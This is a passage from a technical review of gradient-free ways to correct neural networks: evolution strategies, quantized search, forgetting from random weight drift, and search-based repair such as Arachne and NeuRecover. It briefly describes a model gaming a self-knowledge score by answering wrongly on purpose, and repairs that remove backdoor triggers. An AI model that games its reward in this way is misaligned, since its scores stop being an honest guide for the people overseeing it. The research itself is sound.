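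Backpropagation can't use this score directly because every operation from the weights to the score would have to be differentiable, and choosing a word isn't. The score also depends on two separate runs. Reinforcement learning could use the same score, but it would need a backward pass through the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, while ES needs only the score.

The score gives one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate report of whether the model knew it. If it rewarded only accurate reports, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it didn't know. Because correct answers also earn a point, a deliberately wrong answer never earns more than a right one. Park and colleagues added that point to prevent reward hacking, so they evidently thought ES might be vulnerable to it.

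To measure the result, they compared how often the model claimed to know an answer when it was right (the hit rate) and when it was wrong (the false alarm rate):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the claims carry no information, and 1 is moderately good. Simple agreement would be misleading, because a model that answers 90% of questions correctly could score 90% by always claiming to know.

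The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 0.29 to 1.02. Before the correction, it claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, these figures were 71% and 31%. The improvement carried over to other languages and to invented facts that the model had learned before the correction.

The correction also changed the models' accuracy on the factual questions, which rose from 36% to 51% for the 3-billion-parameter model and fell by one point for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The gain isn't an off-target change, because the score rewarded correct answers, but it means the training did more than improve self-knowledge.

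### Searching over integer weights

Integer weights cause two problems for search. The random changes have to be whole steps, and so do the updates.

*QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rounds the random changes up or down at random, so that the rounded values are correct on average. A change of 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. But the two-point estimate uses the change twice, first to measure the slope and then to set the direction of the update. The product of the two values should average 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but if the same rounded number is used both times, it averages 0.3, because 1 × 1 = 1 in 30% of cases. QuZO rounds the change twice, independently, which brings the average back to 0.09. In a 4-bit test, training failed to converge with a single rounding but worked with two.

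QuZO beat backpropagation when both used low-precision numbers throughout. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Llama 2 7B scored 68.1 on reading-comprehension questions after QuZO, compared with 30.0 after training with straight-through gradients. Full-precision gradient training reached 90.7. Zhou and colleagues had not yet implemented the training with real low-precision operations, so results on an integer chip might differ.

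QuZO also rounds its updates at random, which adds noise at every step. Quantized Evolution Strategies (QES), the method of Xu and colleagues, instead carries the rounding error forward until it adds up to a whole step. If ĝ is the ES estimate and e is the error left over from earlier updates, then:

u = αĝ + γe

change in the weight = round(u)

new e = u − round(u)

Suppose each update should raise a weight by 0.2 of a step, and γ is 1. Ordinary rounding would never change the weight. With QES, u grows from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6, which rounds to 1. The weight moves up by one step, and the error becomes −0.4. After ten updates the weight has risen by two steps, the intended total.

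Xu and colleagues prove that the weight stays within half a step of where fractional updates would have taken it. But the proof requires γ to be 1, and their main experiments used 0.9. At that value old errors fade, so a constant update of less than 0.05 steps never accumulates to the 0.5 needed to move the weight. QES therefore reduces the stagnation problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The fading lets QES save memory. Storing the errors as 16-bit numbers would take four times as much memory as the 4-bit weights. QES instead stores only the random seeds and scores from the last 50 updates, and uses them to regenerate the noise and recalculate the errors when needed. It can leave out errors from earlier updates because they have faded to about half a percent of their original size. The table gives percentage accuracy on Countdown after 300 updates.

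| Model | Format | Before | QuZO | QES | QES with stored errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4-bit weights | 3.50 | 5.25 | 16.00 | 18.05 |
| | 8-bit weights | 4.20 | 4.50 | 26.35 | 22.10 |
| | 8-bit weights and activations | 4.20 | 4.20 | 15.35 | 15.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4-bit weights | 2.80 | 14.25 | 31.85 | 33.50 |
| | 8-bit weights | 4.50 | 15.85 | 37.40 | 33.30 |
| | 8-bit weights and activations | 8.20 | 10.75 | 21.35 | 31.70 |

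QES clearly beats QuZO in every row. Xu and colleagues say that recalculating the errors works almost as well as storing them, but for the larger model with 8-bit activations, recalculating them scored more than ten points lower. That format is also the closest to what an integer-only chip would use. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, ES brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 60.5% with unquantized weights, so quantization probably still reduces accuracy a lot, although the two set-ups differ.

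*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces QZO, which avoids whole steps by keeping the integers fixed and applying MeZO's two-point estimate to the fractional scales that groups of weights share. QZO also caps the measured slope, because training often collapsed without a cap.

For example, a group with the integers 3, −2 and 7 and a scale of 0.1 has weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7. Raising the scale to 0.11 changes them to 0.33, −0.22 and 0.77. QZO can't change one of these weights without changing the others in proportion. With 128 weights per group, it adjusts less than 1% as many numbers as a search over all the weights would.

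On some tasks, QZO came close to gradient fine-tuning. It raised a 4-bit Llama 2 7B model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 58.5% to 90.0%, while gradient fine-tuning of the 16-bit model reached 92.8%. QZO used 5 gigabytes of memory, and gradient fine-tuning used 26. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, QZO raised a 4-bit OPT model's accuracy from 53.8% to 61.7%, far below the 79.8% that gradient fine-tuning reached with 16-bit weights. QZO can't be used on the integer language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained, because it works by adjusting fractional scales and that model has none.

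### Testing many copies at once

Populations of thousands are slow on ordinary hardware because of both the arithmetic and the memory transfers. A graphics card is fast when it can load a weight matrix once and use it for many inputs. In standard ES, every copy of the model has a different matrix, so the card spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, builds each random change E from two thin matrices, A and B:

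E = ABᵀ / √r

Here r is the number of columns in A and B, and it can be as small as 1. For a matrix M with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full random change has 16.8 million entries. With r = 1, A and B have 8,192 between them. The output of an altered copy for an input x then splits into two parts:

(M + σE)x = Mx + σA(Bᵀx) / √r

Every copy uses the same M, so the card can calculate Mx for all copies together. The second part differs from copy to copy but takes very little computation. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters and large populations, and training reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model. The copies can also be tested without overwriting M, so rounding M's weights doesn't affect the test, though the final update still has to be written to M.

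Using thin matrices hardly restricts the final update. The sum of many rank-one changes can have a rank as high as the number of copies, so with enough copies the update can change the matrix in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the difference from standard ES shrinks in proportion to 1/r and, under certain smoothness conditions, disappears as the model grows, even with r = 1.

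### What the corrector has to supply

Search needs a score that measures the fault and differs between the copies. Sun and colleagues point out that a problem contributes nothing to the update if no copy solves it. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a given problem, all of them fail in 74% of iterations with 30 copies, but almost never with 1,000. Their method, DART-ES, gives more weight to problems that few copies have solved and repeats them more often.

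A finer score can also help. Malladi and colleagues tried maximising accuracy directly, which backpropagation can't do. This worked nearly as well as minimising the ordinary loss on sentiment (92.7% against 93.3%), but much worse on sorting questions into types (68.6% against 94.3%). The ordinary loss can fall when the right answer becomes slightly more probable, even before the model's answer changes. A corrector who can read the model's probabilities should therefore usually include them in the score.

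The corrector also needs enough examples of the fault. If a classifier mislabels one picture in 10,000, a random batch of 1,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, which leaves the search nothing to improve. A better training set combines known failures, similar cases, and examples where the behaviour should stay the same. Shang and colleagues used 1,000 training examples for most of their tasks. So did Malladi and colleagues, who also came close to the performance of gradient fine-tuning on some simple tasks with only 16 examples per category.

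With 200 examples, 30 copies and 1,000 iterations, the model has to produce 6 million replies. At 100 replies per second, this takes about 17 hours. Nobody can grade that many by hand, so the score has to come from a program or another model. If that grader makes systematic mistakes, copies that benefit from them will score well, and the update will move the model towards those copies.

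## How much else changes when a fix is found by search?

When Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to shorten a model's answers, they checked its output only on prompts for that task. Later experiments tested skills unrelated to the training, and ES usually damaged those more than the gradient-based method GRPO did. Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting, which, unlike unlearning, is unintended.

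### Similar scores, much larger changes

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on four maths and reasoning tasks, using 200 examples per task. In seven of the eight model-task pairs, ES came within about 4 percentage points of GRPO. The exception was Llama on the number puzzle Countdown, where ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%.

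They also tested the Qwen model on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, at intervals during its Countdown training. With ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped rising after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from the original model as GRPO had, measured by the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their old values, while ES changed most of them by more than that. These results come from one model and one earlier skill, with only 30 altered copies per step.

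In a broader test, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks in a row: Countdown, maths problems, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. ES had 100 iterations per task. In separate runs on single tasks, ES beat GRPO on three of the four with that many iterations, though it used about 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO. With 300 iterations per task, ES beat GRPO on all four, but when it trained on the tasks in sequence, performance on the earlier ones fell badly.

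After the whole sequence, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had fallen by 3.7 points, while the GRPO model's had risen by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

With ES, later training also eroded earlier training. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on Countdown was 74.5% just after ES training on that task and 64.9% after training on three more tasks. With GRPO, it went from 69.2% to 70.5%. An owner who makes a series of corrections with ES should therefore retest the old ones each time.

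Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each round of training changed the model's output on the three other tasks, relative to the change on the trained task. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO. The standard deviation between runs was 0.41 for ES, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

### A random walk in billions of directions

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes with a short calculation. In the many directions that hardly affect the score, a copy's random change ε has nothing to do with its normalised score Z. But the ES update, with step size α and N copies, still adds (α/N) Σ Zₙεₙ to each weight, and a sum of 30 unrelated products is almost never exactly zero. Each product has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of N and the change has a variance of α²/N. Variances add up over T steps, and squared changes add up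 over d weights:

expected squared distance = α²Td/N

This is a random walk. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. After 100 steps, the expected squared distance is 7,500, so the distance is about 87. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles the distance to about 173.

| ES steps so far | Predicted distance | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
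| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula fits closely even though it has no adjustable constants and does not depend on what the model was learning. The weights would have moved almost exactly as far if the scores had been random. In a longer test of 500 steps, the squared distance stayed within 4% of the prediction for both Qwen and Llama.

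ES still learns because its useful movement always goes in the same direction. If the score rises linearly along some direction, ES moves along it by at most α per step on average, or 0.075 after 100 steps. That is less than a thousandth of the total distance, but the random walk is spread over 4 billion directions and typically moves only α√(T/N), or 0.0014, in any one of them. The useful movement can therefore be about 50 times as large as the noise in that direction.

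The same figure of 0.0014 is close to 0.0015, the size of the noise in each trial copy. So after 100 steps, the corrected model is about as far from the original as each copy was in the first step.

The walk also continues after learning has stopped, because ES normalises the scores and so takes a full-sized step even when the differences between copies are tiny and due to chance. This would explain why Abdi and colleagues saw HellaSwag accuracy fall long after Countdown accuracy had stopped rising. GRPO's distance, by contrast, levelled off within about 50 steps in the longer test.

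Two further checks support the theory. Models partway between the ES and GRPO solutions did about as well on the trained tasks as either one, so the random part of the change does little harm on those tasks. Moving the weights further in the direction of the ES change lowered scores on unrelated tests about as much as moving them in a random direction.

### Does the lost skill come back?

The laboratory that developed this form of ES has since replied to its critics. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on six other tests. HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 iterations and returned to its original level by iteration 500. They conclude that the skill had drifted and that ES had not destroyed it.

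The paper's averages make this less reassuring. Over three runs, HellaSwag accuracy at the end of training was still 8.2 points below the original, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so at least one run can't have recovered. A random walk may drift back towards good settings for an earlier skill, but optimizing for the Countdown score doesn't steer it there.

Their stronger objection is that GRPO can also weaken earlier skills, depending on the task. When they trained the same model on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, GRPO lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by 10.1 points on average, while ES lowered it by only 0.3. Across all their combinations of models and tasks, though, the median change in an earlier skill was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

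Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found little forgetting in four models, although ES had moved them 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO had. They suspect that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting to a small training set. That could well be right, but someone correcting a model often has only a few examples of the fault, and so could run into the same problem.

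ES also learned less in these experiments, so it had less opportunity to damage anything else. On school maths problems, it raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 70.3% to 73.2%, while GRPO reached 78.1%. ES made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse.

Ba and colleagues also show that much of the weight change is unnecessary. They restored the trained models' least-changed weights to their original values, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until only a small share of the changes was left. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 92% of the changes were no larger than 0.0015, about the size of a single ES step. Undoing all of those reduced the model's distance from its original weights by only 36%. This trimming requires only subtraction and a few test runs, so a corrector could try it after any search.

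### Shortening the walk

According to the formula, more copies per step should shorten the walk. Going from 30 copies to 256 divides the expected distance by 2.9, but each step takes 8.5 times as many forward passes.

In theory, halving the step size α should work as well as doubling the number of copies. Each step then makes half as much useful movement, so the search needs twice as many steps. The distance α√(Td/N) shrinks by a factor of √2 either way, and the number of forward passes is the same. Unlike copies, however, steps can't run in parallel.

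Schweighofer and colleagues propose a way to save the extra passes, which they call anchored weight decay. After each ordinary ES update, it pulls every weight back towards its original value θ₀:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

With their settings of α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each step removes 0.5% of the distance travelled so far. The pull is negligible at first and grows as the model moves away, until it cancels the average outward drift. The walk then levels off at about the distance that an unrestrained walk covers in 100 steps. Without the pull, a run of 500 steps would end √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far out. This agrees well with their measurements, in which the pull reduced the distance about as much as using 128 copies, which should divide it by 2.1.

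A second version pulls each weight back toward its original value by a fixed amount and stops when the weight reaches it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on Countdown, with standard deviations over three runs. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU and one of the six other tests.

| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tests | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
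| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 ± 4.7 | −6.5 ± 2.6 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 ± 1.9 | −2.4 ± 0.7 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| ES, 30 copies, proportional pull | +43.8 | −1.0 ± 2.4 | −2.6 ± 0.9 |
| ES, 30 copies, fixed pull | +44.3 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −3.5 ± 2.0 |
| GRPO | +46.9 | +0.5 ± 0.9 | −2.3 ± 1.7 |

Anchored weight decay works, and it adds only 1% to 2% to the running time. The corrector has to keep a copy of the original weights, but can store it in ordinary memory outside the graphics card. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest choosing λ by starting with a strong pull toward the original weights and weakening it until it no longer hurts performance on the new task.

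Off-target skills can change even when the average change is near zero. With 256 copies, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 4.2 points and accuracy on ProofWriter rose by 6.5, though both figures varied a lot between runs. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), the laboratory's own post about the work, presents anchored weight decay as safe even where an owner can't accept any loss of earlier skills. The remaining drop of about 3 points on MMLU-Pro doesn't support that. Schweighofer and colleagues also did not test whether anchored weight decay preserves the effects of safety training, such as refusing dangerous requests.

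Even with the pull, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, but the two methods changed the model's output on the other tests by similar amounts. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of damage when comparing ES with a gradient method, though it is useful for comparing two ES runs on the same model.

Integer weights would need a different form of the pull, because they can't move back by 0.5% of a step. After each update, the corrector could instead restore a random 0.5% of the weights to their original values, which gives the same pull on average. Schweighofer and colleagues tested only ordinary 16-bit weights.

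### Learning new classes with forward passes

In *ZeroFlow*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained vision transformer new image classes in ten successive groups, without showing it the earlier groups again. They compared backpropagation with seven methods that use only forward passes. Most of these were versions of the two-point estimate that MeZO uses, with one random direction per step.

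The table shows results with EASE, a training scheme that freezes the pretrained network and adds a small trainable module for each group. The sign method keeps only the sign of each entry in the estimated gradient. Accuracy is the average over the ten stages, and a lower forgetting score is better.

| Image collection | Accuracy: backpropagation | Plain two-point | Sign | Forgetting: backpropagation | Plain two-point | Sign |
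|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2 | 78.6 | 83.2 | 7.3 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 61.2 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| OmniBenchmark | 74.7 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 15.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 |

The plain forward-only method caused twice as much forgetting as backpropagation on CIFAR-100 and was less accurate on all four collections. Feng and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that forward-only methods match or beat backpropagation almost everywhere. With APER, the other training scheme they tried, the plain method and backpropagation gave nearly identical results (82.33% and 82.31% on CIFAR-100), which suggests that the choice of optimiser hardly matters there. The plain method did use less memory than backpropagation (2.4 gigabytes instead of 12.1) and took about half as long per pass through the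 data.

These results are still much better than the language-model experiments would suggest. The main reason is probably that the pretrained weights are frozen, so a random walk can change only the small added modules.

Feng and colleagues also tried to make the search less noisy by setting a random 90% of each estimated gradient to zero. On ImageNet-A, the model learned new classes better and average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.5%, but it forgot more of the old classes, and its forgetting score worsened from 11.1 to 12.3.

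### Correcting one narrow fault

None of these experiments used search to fix a single narrow fault and then measured unrelated skills, so what follows is inference.

Strictly, the random walk takes place only in the directions that the task leaves free, so if the task constrains r directions, the d in the formula becomes d − r. With 4 billion weights, raising r from 10 to 10,000 barely changes the distance. A narrow correction should therefore drift about as far per step as a broad one.

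The drift is probably more harmful, though, because a narrow score protects fewer abilities. A maths task requires reading, arithmetic and correct formatting, so copies that lose any of these abilities score badly and the update moves away from them. If the score measures only whether a classifier labels delivery vans correctly, a copy that can no longer recognise bicycles scores as well as one that can.

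A narrow correction may also need fewer steps. If 10 steps are enough in Hoy and colleagues' set-up, the expected distance is 27 instead of 87. The corrector should stop as soon as the fault is gone. A score that counts right answers helps, because once all the copies answer correctly, their scores tie and the update is zero. A finer score based on probabilities makes the search faster at the start, but it keeps differing slightly between copies, so the walk continues.

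The corrector can also protect existing behaviour by scoring each candidate fix on examples where the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) reports that plain ES caused severe forgetting of earlier tasks when it trained simulated bodies to move in a sequence of different ways, and that replaying the earlier tasks reduced the forgetting. It makes sense to combine such examples with anchored weight decay, which protects every skill a little, because the examples protect only the skills they exercise.

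Side effects are harder to predict after a search than after a rank-one edit, where they depend on the overlap between keys. For ES, the formula predicts how far the weights will move but not which skills will get worse. The three Countdown runs with 30 copies and no pull differed only in their random numbers, yet the change in accuracy on school maths problems averaged −9.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.5.

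A corrector can use that variation by running the search several times with different random seeds and keeping the model that fixes the fault with the smallest loss of performance on a broad set of other tests. The chosen model then needs to be checked on a fresh set of tests, because the best result from several runs will be partly due to luck.

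## Does searching over only a few weights give a more precise repair?

The random drift of evolution strategies grows with the square root of the number of weights, so searching over 1,000 weights instead of 4 billion would make the drift 2,000 times smaller with the same settings. Search-based repair picks a similarly small set of suspect weights, tries new values for them, and scores each candidate by the faults it fixes and the correct behaviour it keeps. The idea comes from software engineering, where repair tools generate candidate patches for a program and test each one.

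### A swarm of candidate repairs

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019; journal version 2022) introduced Arachne, an early version for image classifiers. Arachne considers only the weights of the last layer. For each weight, it uses the misclassified inputs to calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and the weight multiplied by the activation it acts on. It shortlists the weights with the largest derivatives, then drops any weight if another on the list has higher values for both.

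Arachne therefore picks its suspects partly by gradient, but this rarely requires backpropagation. With the usual classification loss, the derivative for the last-layer weight that connects activation i to class j is

(probability of class j − target) × activation i

where the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. One forward pass supplies everything in this formula, so the earlier layers can contain thresholds or integers.

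Arachne then searches with particle swarm optimisation:

1. Create a swarm of particles. Each particle is a list x of values for the chosen weights, with a velocity v that starts at zero.
2. Write each particle's values into the model, run the model on the known failures and on a sample of inputs it gets right, and calculate a score called the fitness.
3. Record the best position each particle has found so far, p, and the best that any particle has found, g.
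4. Move every particle using the formulas below, then return to step 2.

new v = χ [v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)]

new x = x + new v

The random numbers r₁ and r₂ lie between 0 and a limit φ, and χ slows the particles so that they settle. When φ is 4.1, χ is 0.73. Suppose a weight is at 0.2 with a velocity of 0.1, its own best value is 0.3, and the swarm's best is 0.5. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 1, the new velocity is 0.73 × (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3) = 0.33, so the weight moves to 0.53, just past the swarm's best.

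The fitness rewards fixing failures and keeping correct answers:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of failures the candidate fixes, and N_intact is the number of sampled correct answers it keeps. L_neg and L_pos are the model's losses on the failures and on the sampled correct answers. Including these losses lets the fitness improve before any answer changes.

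In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, Arachne reduced the most common type of error by 27.5% without extra training data. Sohn and colleagues saw Arachne as a way to patch a network until someone could retrain it.

### Choosing neurons by intervention

CARE, which Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced, needs no derivatives to choose its suspects. Much like activation patching, it forces one hidden neuron at a time to a chosen value and measures the effect on the fault. For a neuron that is either on or off, the average causal effect is

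average of y with the neuron forced on − average of y with the neuron forced off

where y measures the unwanted behaviour. CARE ranks the hidden neurons in every layer, takes the top 10%, and runs a particle swarm over their weights. It stops when the fault is below a set threshold, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after about 100 rounds.

In tests, CARE reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to under 1%. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network give an attacker's chosen label to any input containing it. In networks that favoured one group of people over another, CARE improved fairness by 62% on average.

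The evidence on side effects is weaker. The CARE paper defines the distance between the original and repaired networks as the share of inputs on which they disagree, but it measures only the difference in accuracy. A repair that fixed 500 images and broke 500 others would have a measured distance of zero.

### Counting the new errors

*NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) counted fixed and broken images separately. Its method finds the images that the network stopped getting right during the last epoch, or pass through the training data, and those it started getting right. It then searches over weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the first group, but excludes those that strongly affect the second. This requires a saved copy of the earlier network and gradients for all the fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output.

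NeuRecover also replaces the counts in Arachne's fitness with fractions:

fitness = (N_patched / failures + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + α (N_intact / correct examples + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

Suppose there are 1,000 failures and 200 correct examples, and a candidate fixes 300 of the failures but breaks 100 of the correct answers. If we ignore the loss terms, Arachne's fitness rises by 300 − 100 = 200, so its search favours this candidate. With α = 1, NeuRecover's fitness changes by 300/1,000 − 100/200 = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so its search rejects the candidate.

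The choice of fitness function mattered more than the choice of weights. For VGG16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10, switching from NeuRecover's fitness function to Arachne's raised the share of correct answers that the repair broke from 4.1% to 18.7%. Changing the rules for selecting weights shifted that share by at most 2 percentage points.

A test of narrow repairs targeted cats mistaken for dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts mistaken for T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table converts the reported percentages into approximate numbers of images, out of 10,000 test images per dataset. "Fixed" includes only cats or shirts, while "broken" includes images of any class.

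| Images and network | NeuRecover: fixed | Broken | Arachne: fixed | Broken | Retraining: fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 56 | 131 | 169 | 483 | 161 | 945 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 16 | 40 | 113 | 301 | 59 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 36 | 117 | 298 | 1,369 | 57 | 493 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 24 | 49 | 56 | 262 | 66 | 284 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 5 | 25 | 23 | 67 | 37 | 256 |
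| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 8 | 17 | 292 | 1,319 | 38 | 192 |

For each image fixed in the target class, NeuRecover broke two to five others, Arachne three to five, and retraining four to nine. The methods also fixed images in other classes, so NeuRecover changed overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Arachne lowered overall accuracy in all six cases, by up to 9 points.

The search was therefore more precise than retraining, but NeuRecover broke few answers partly because it changed few. The comparison also favors the search because Tokui and colleagues retrained each network from scratch, which changes many answers whatever data is added. Fine-tuning might have broken fewer. They also had to write their own version of Arachne because its code was not public. When any fix counted, retraining was clearly better. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it fixed about 690 images and broke 410, while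 NeuRecover fixed 320 and broke 330.

### Can a repair avoid new errors altogether?

Fujitsu customers used to ordinary software may expect an update to break nothing. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to meet that standard with a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. Nobody had saved the network's training history, so they used a simpler version of NeuRecover that doesn't need it. Half of the particles in the search started from the original weights, and an optional rule gave a fitness of zero to any candidate that misclassified even one of the sampled inputs that the original network had classified correctly.

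Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 settings with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid new errors on some images. For front and rear views, they found settings that caused no new errors, but the improvement was small. When they required no new errors on either the training or the test images, the search fixed very few images, sometimes one or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged. They chose the settings by hand while looking for repairs without new errors, so even the repairs that met this goal may be partly luck.

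Adding more correct examples made the problem worse. With α = 6 and 500 correct examples, breaking one image lowers fitness by 6/500 = 0.012. With 1,000 examples, it lowers fitness by only 0.006, and the search broke more images. Anyone who adds correct examples should therefore raise α in proportion.

### Adjusting a few numbers that affect everything

*Evolutionary Retrofitting* (Videau, Zameshina and colleagues, 2024) presents AfterLearnER, which adjusts a small set of numbers that influence every output instead of looking for suspect weights. It can use any score supplied by a person or program. In a network that plays the video game Doom, it searched over 35 scaling factors in the last layer and raised the ratio of kills to deaths from 3.61 to at most 3.72. In a speech system, it adjusted two constants that the programmers had set by hand. Picking the best of eight runs with two tries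 each lowered the word error rate from 7.84 to 7.07 on average.

These improvements take little compute, but they suit general tuning better than narrow correction. If a number affects every output, adjusting it to change how a classifier treats delivery vans will also change how it treats everything else.

Short searches do have one advantage, which is that they are less likely to find a fix that works only on the examples used for scoring. Suppose a search has n rounds of λ candidates and keeps the best one each time. Each round has λ possible winners, so the search can end in at most λⁿ different models. If δ is the probability that a given model's measured score is misleading by more than some margin, then

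probability that the chosen model's score is misleading ≤ λⁿδ

For accuracy measured on 1,000 random examples and a margin of 10 percentage points, a standard inequality shows that δ is at most about 4 in a billion. The risk is then at most 4% for ten rounds of five candidates. For a search as long as NeuRecover's, with up to 100 rounds of 200 particles, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Such a search may still work well on new examples, but only a test on new examples can show whether it does.

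In the speech experiment, three runs of 80 tries had an average error rate of 7.54, worse than the eight very short runs. The results varied a lot, so they support the theory only weakly.

### Evolving an integer network one layer at a time

Particle swarms move through fractional values, which integer weights can't take. *Evolutionary Fine Tuning of Quantized Convolution-Based Deep Learning Models* (Pietron, 2026) instead tries only valid integer settings. The method first measures how much accuracy the network loses when each layer alone is quantized, and starts with the layer that causes the smallest loss. It makes 32 copies of that layer and changes a random 2% of the weights in each copy by one or two integer steps. It then keeps the best copies, repeats this for 64 rounds, and moves to the next layer.

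On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this raised the accuracy of a 6-bit ResNet18 from 62.0% to 68.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original network. A 5-bit VGG16 rose from 54.7% to 69.6%, compared with 71.6% before quantization. Pietron doesn't mention using separate images to score the candidates, so some of the gain may come from overfitting.

The search also covers more than 2% of the weights in total. If changes accumulate over all 64 rounds, they can affect up to 73% of a layer's weights. The method repairs general rounding damage very well, but the experiments don't test whether it can correct one behaviour without changing the rest.

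### Language models that edit weights by reading them

A language model can sometimes work out a repair from the weights alone. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, Urban (2026) gave several Claude models the weights of a small CIFAR-10 classifier as text. Rounding its 20,280 weights to 4 bits had lowered its accuracy from 81.42% to 60.39%. The Claude models could not run code, see any images or test the classifier.

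Claude Opus 5.5 worked through the network in sections and changed 1,364 weights, which raised accuracy to 77.95%. It did this by balancing the rounding errors within each kernel, a 3×3 block of weights that slides across the image. If s is the size of a rounding step, x̄ is the average input under the kernel and E is the sum of its nine rounding errors in steps, then on a smooth patch of image

error in the kernel's output ≈ s × x̄ × E

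Ordinary rounding keeps each of the nine errors small but doesn't make them cancel. In one of Urban's examples, the errors add up to 1.35 steps. One weight, 1.55, rounds up to 2. Rounding it down to 1 instead makes that weight slightly less accurate but reduces the sum to 0.35, so the output error on a smooth patch falls by about three quarters.

A short program that applied the same rule reached 77.80% in milliseconds, while the Opus run would have cost about $13. AdaRound, which uses example images to learn which way to round each weight, reached 80.71%. A language model is a poor choice for this job, but Opus did find a suitable rule and apply it almost without mistakes by reading numbers.

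Opus also had a lot of help from the prompt, which gave the drop in accuracy and listed each weight beside its rounded value. When Opus received only the original weights and a request to quantize them, it did little more than ordinary rounding and reached 60.58%. Each result comes from a single run, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no edits under the conditions in which Opus succeeded.

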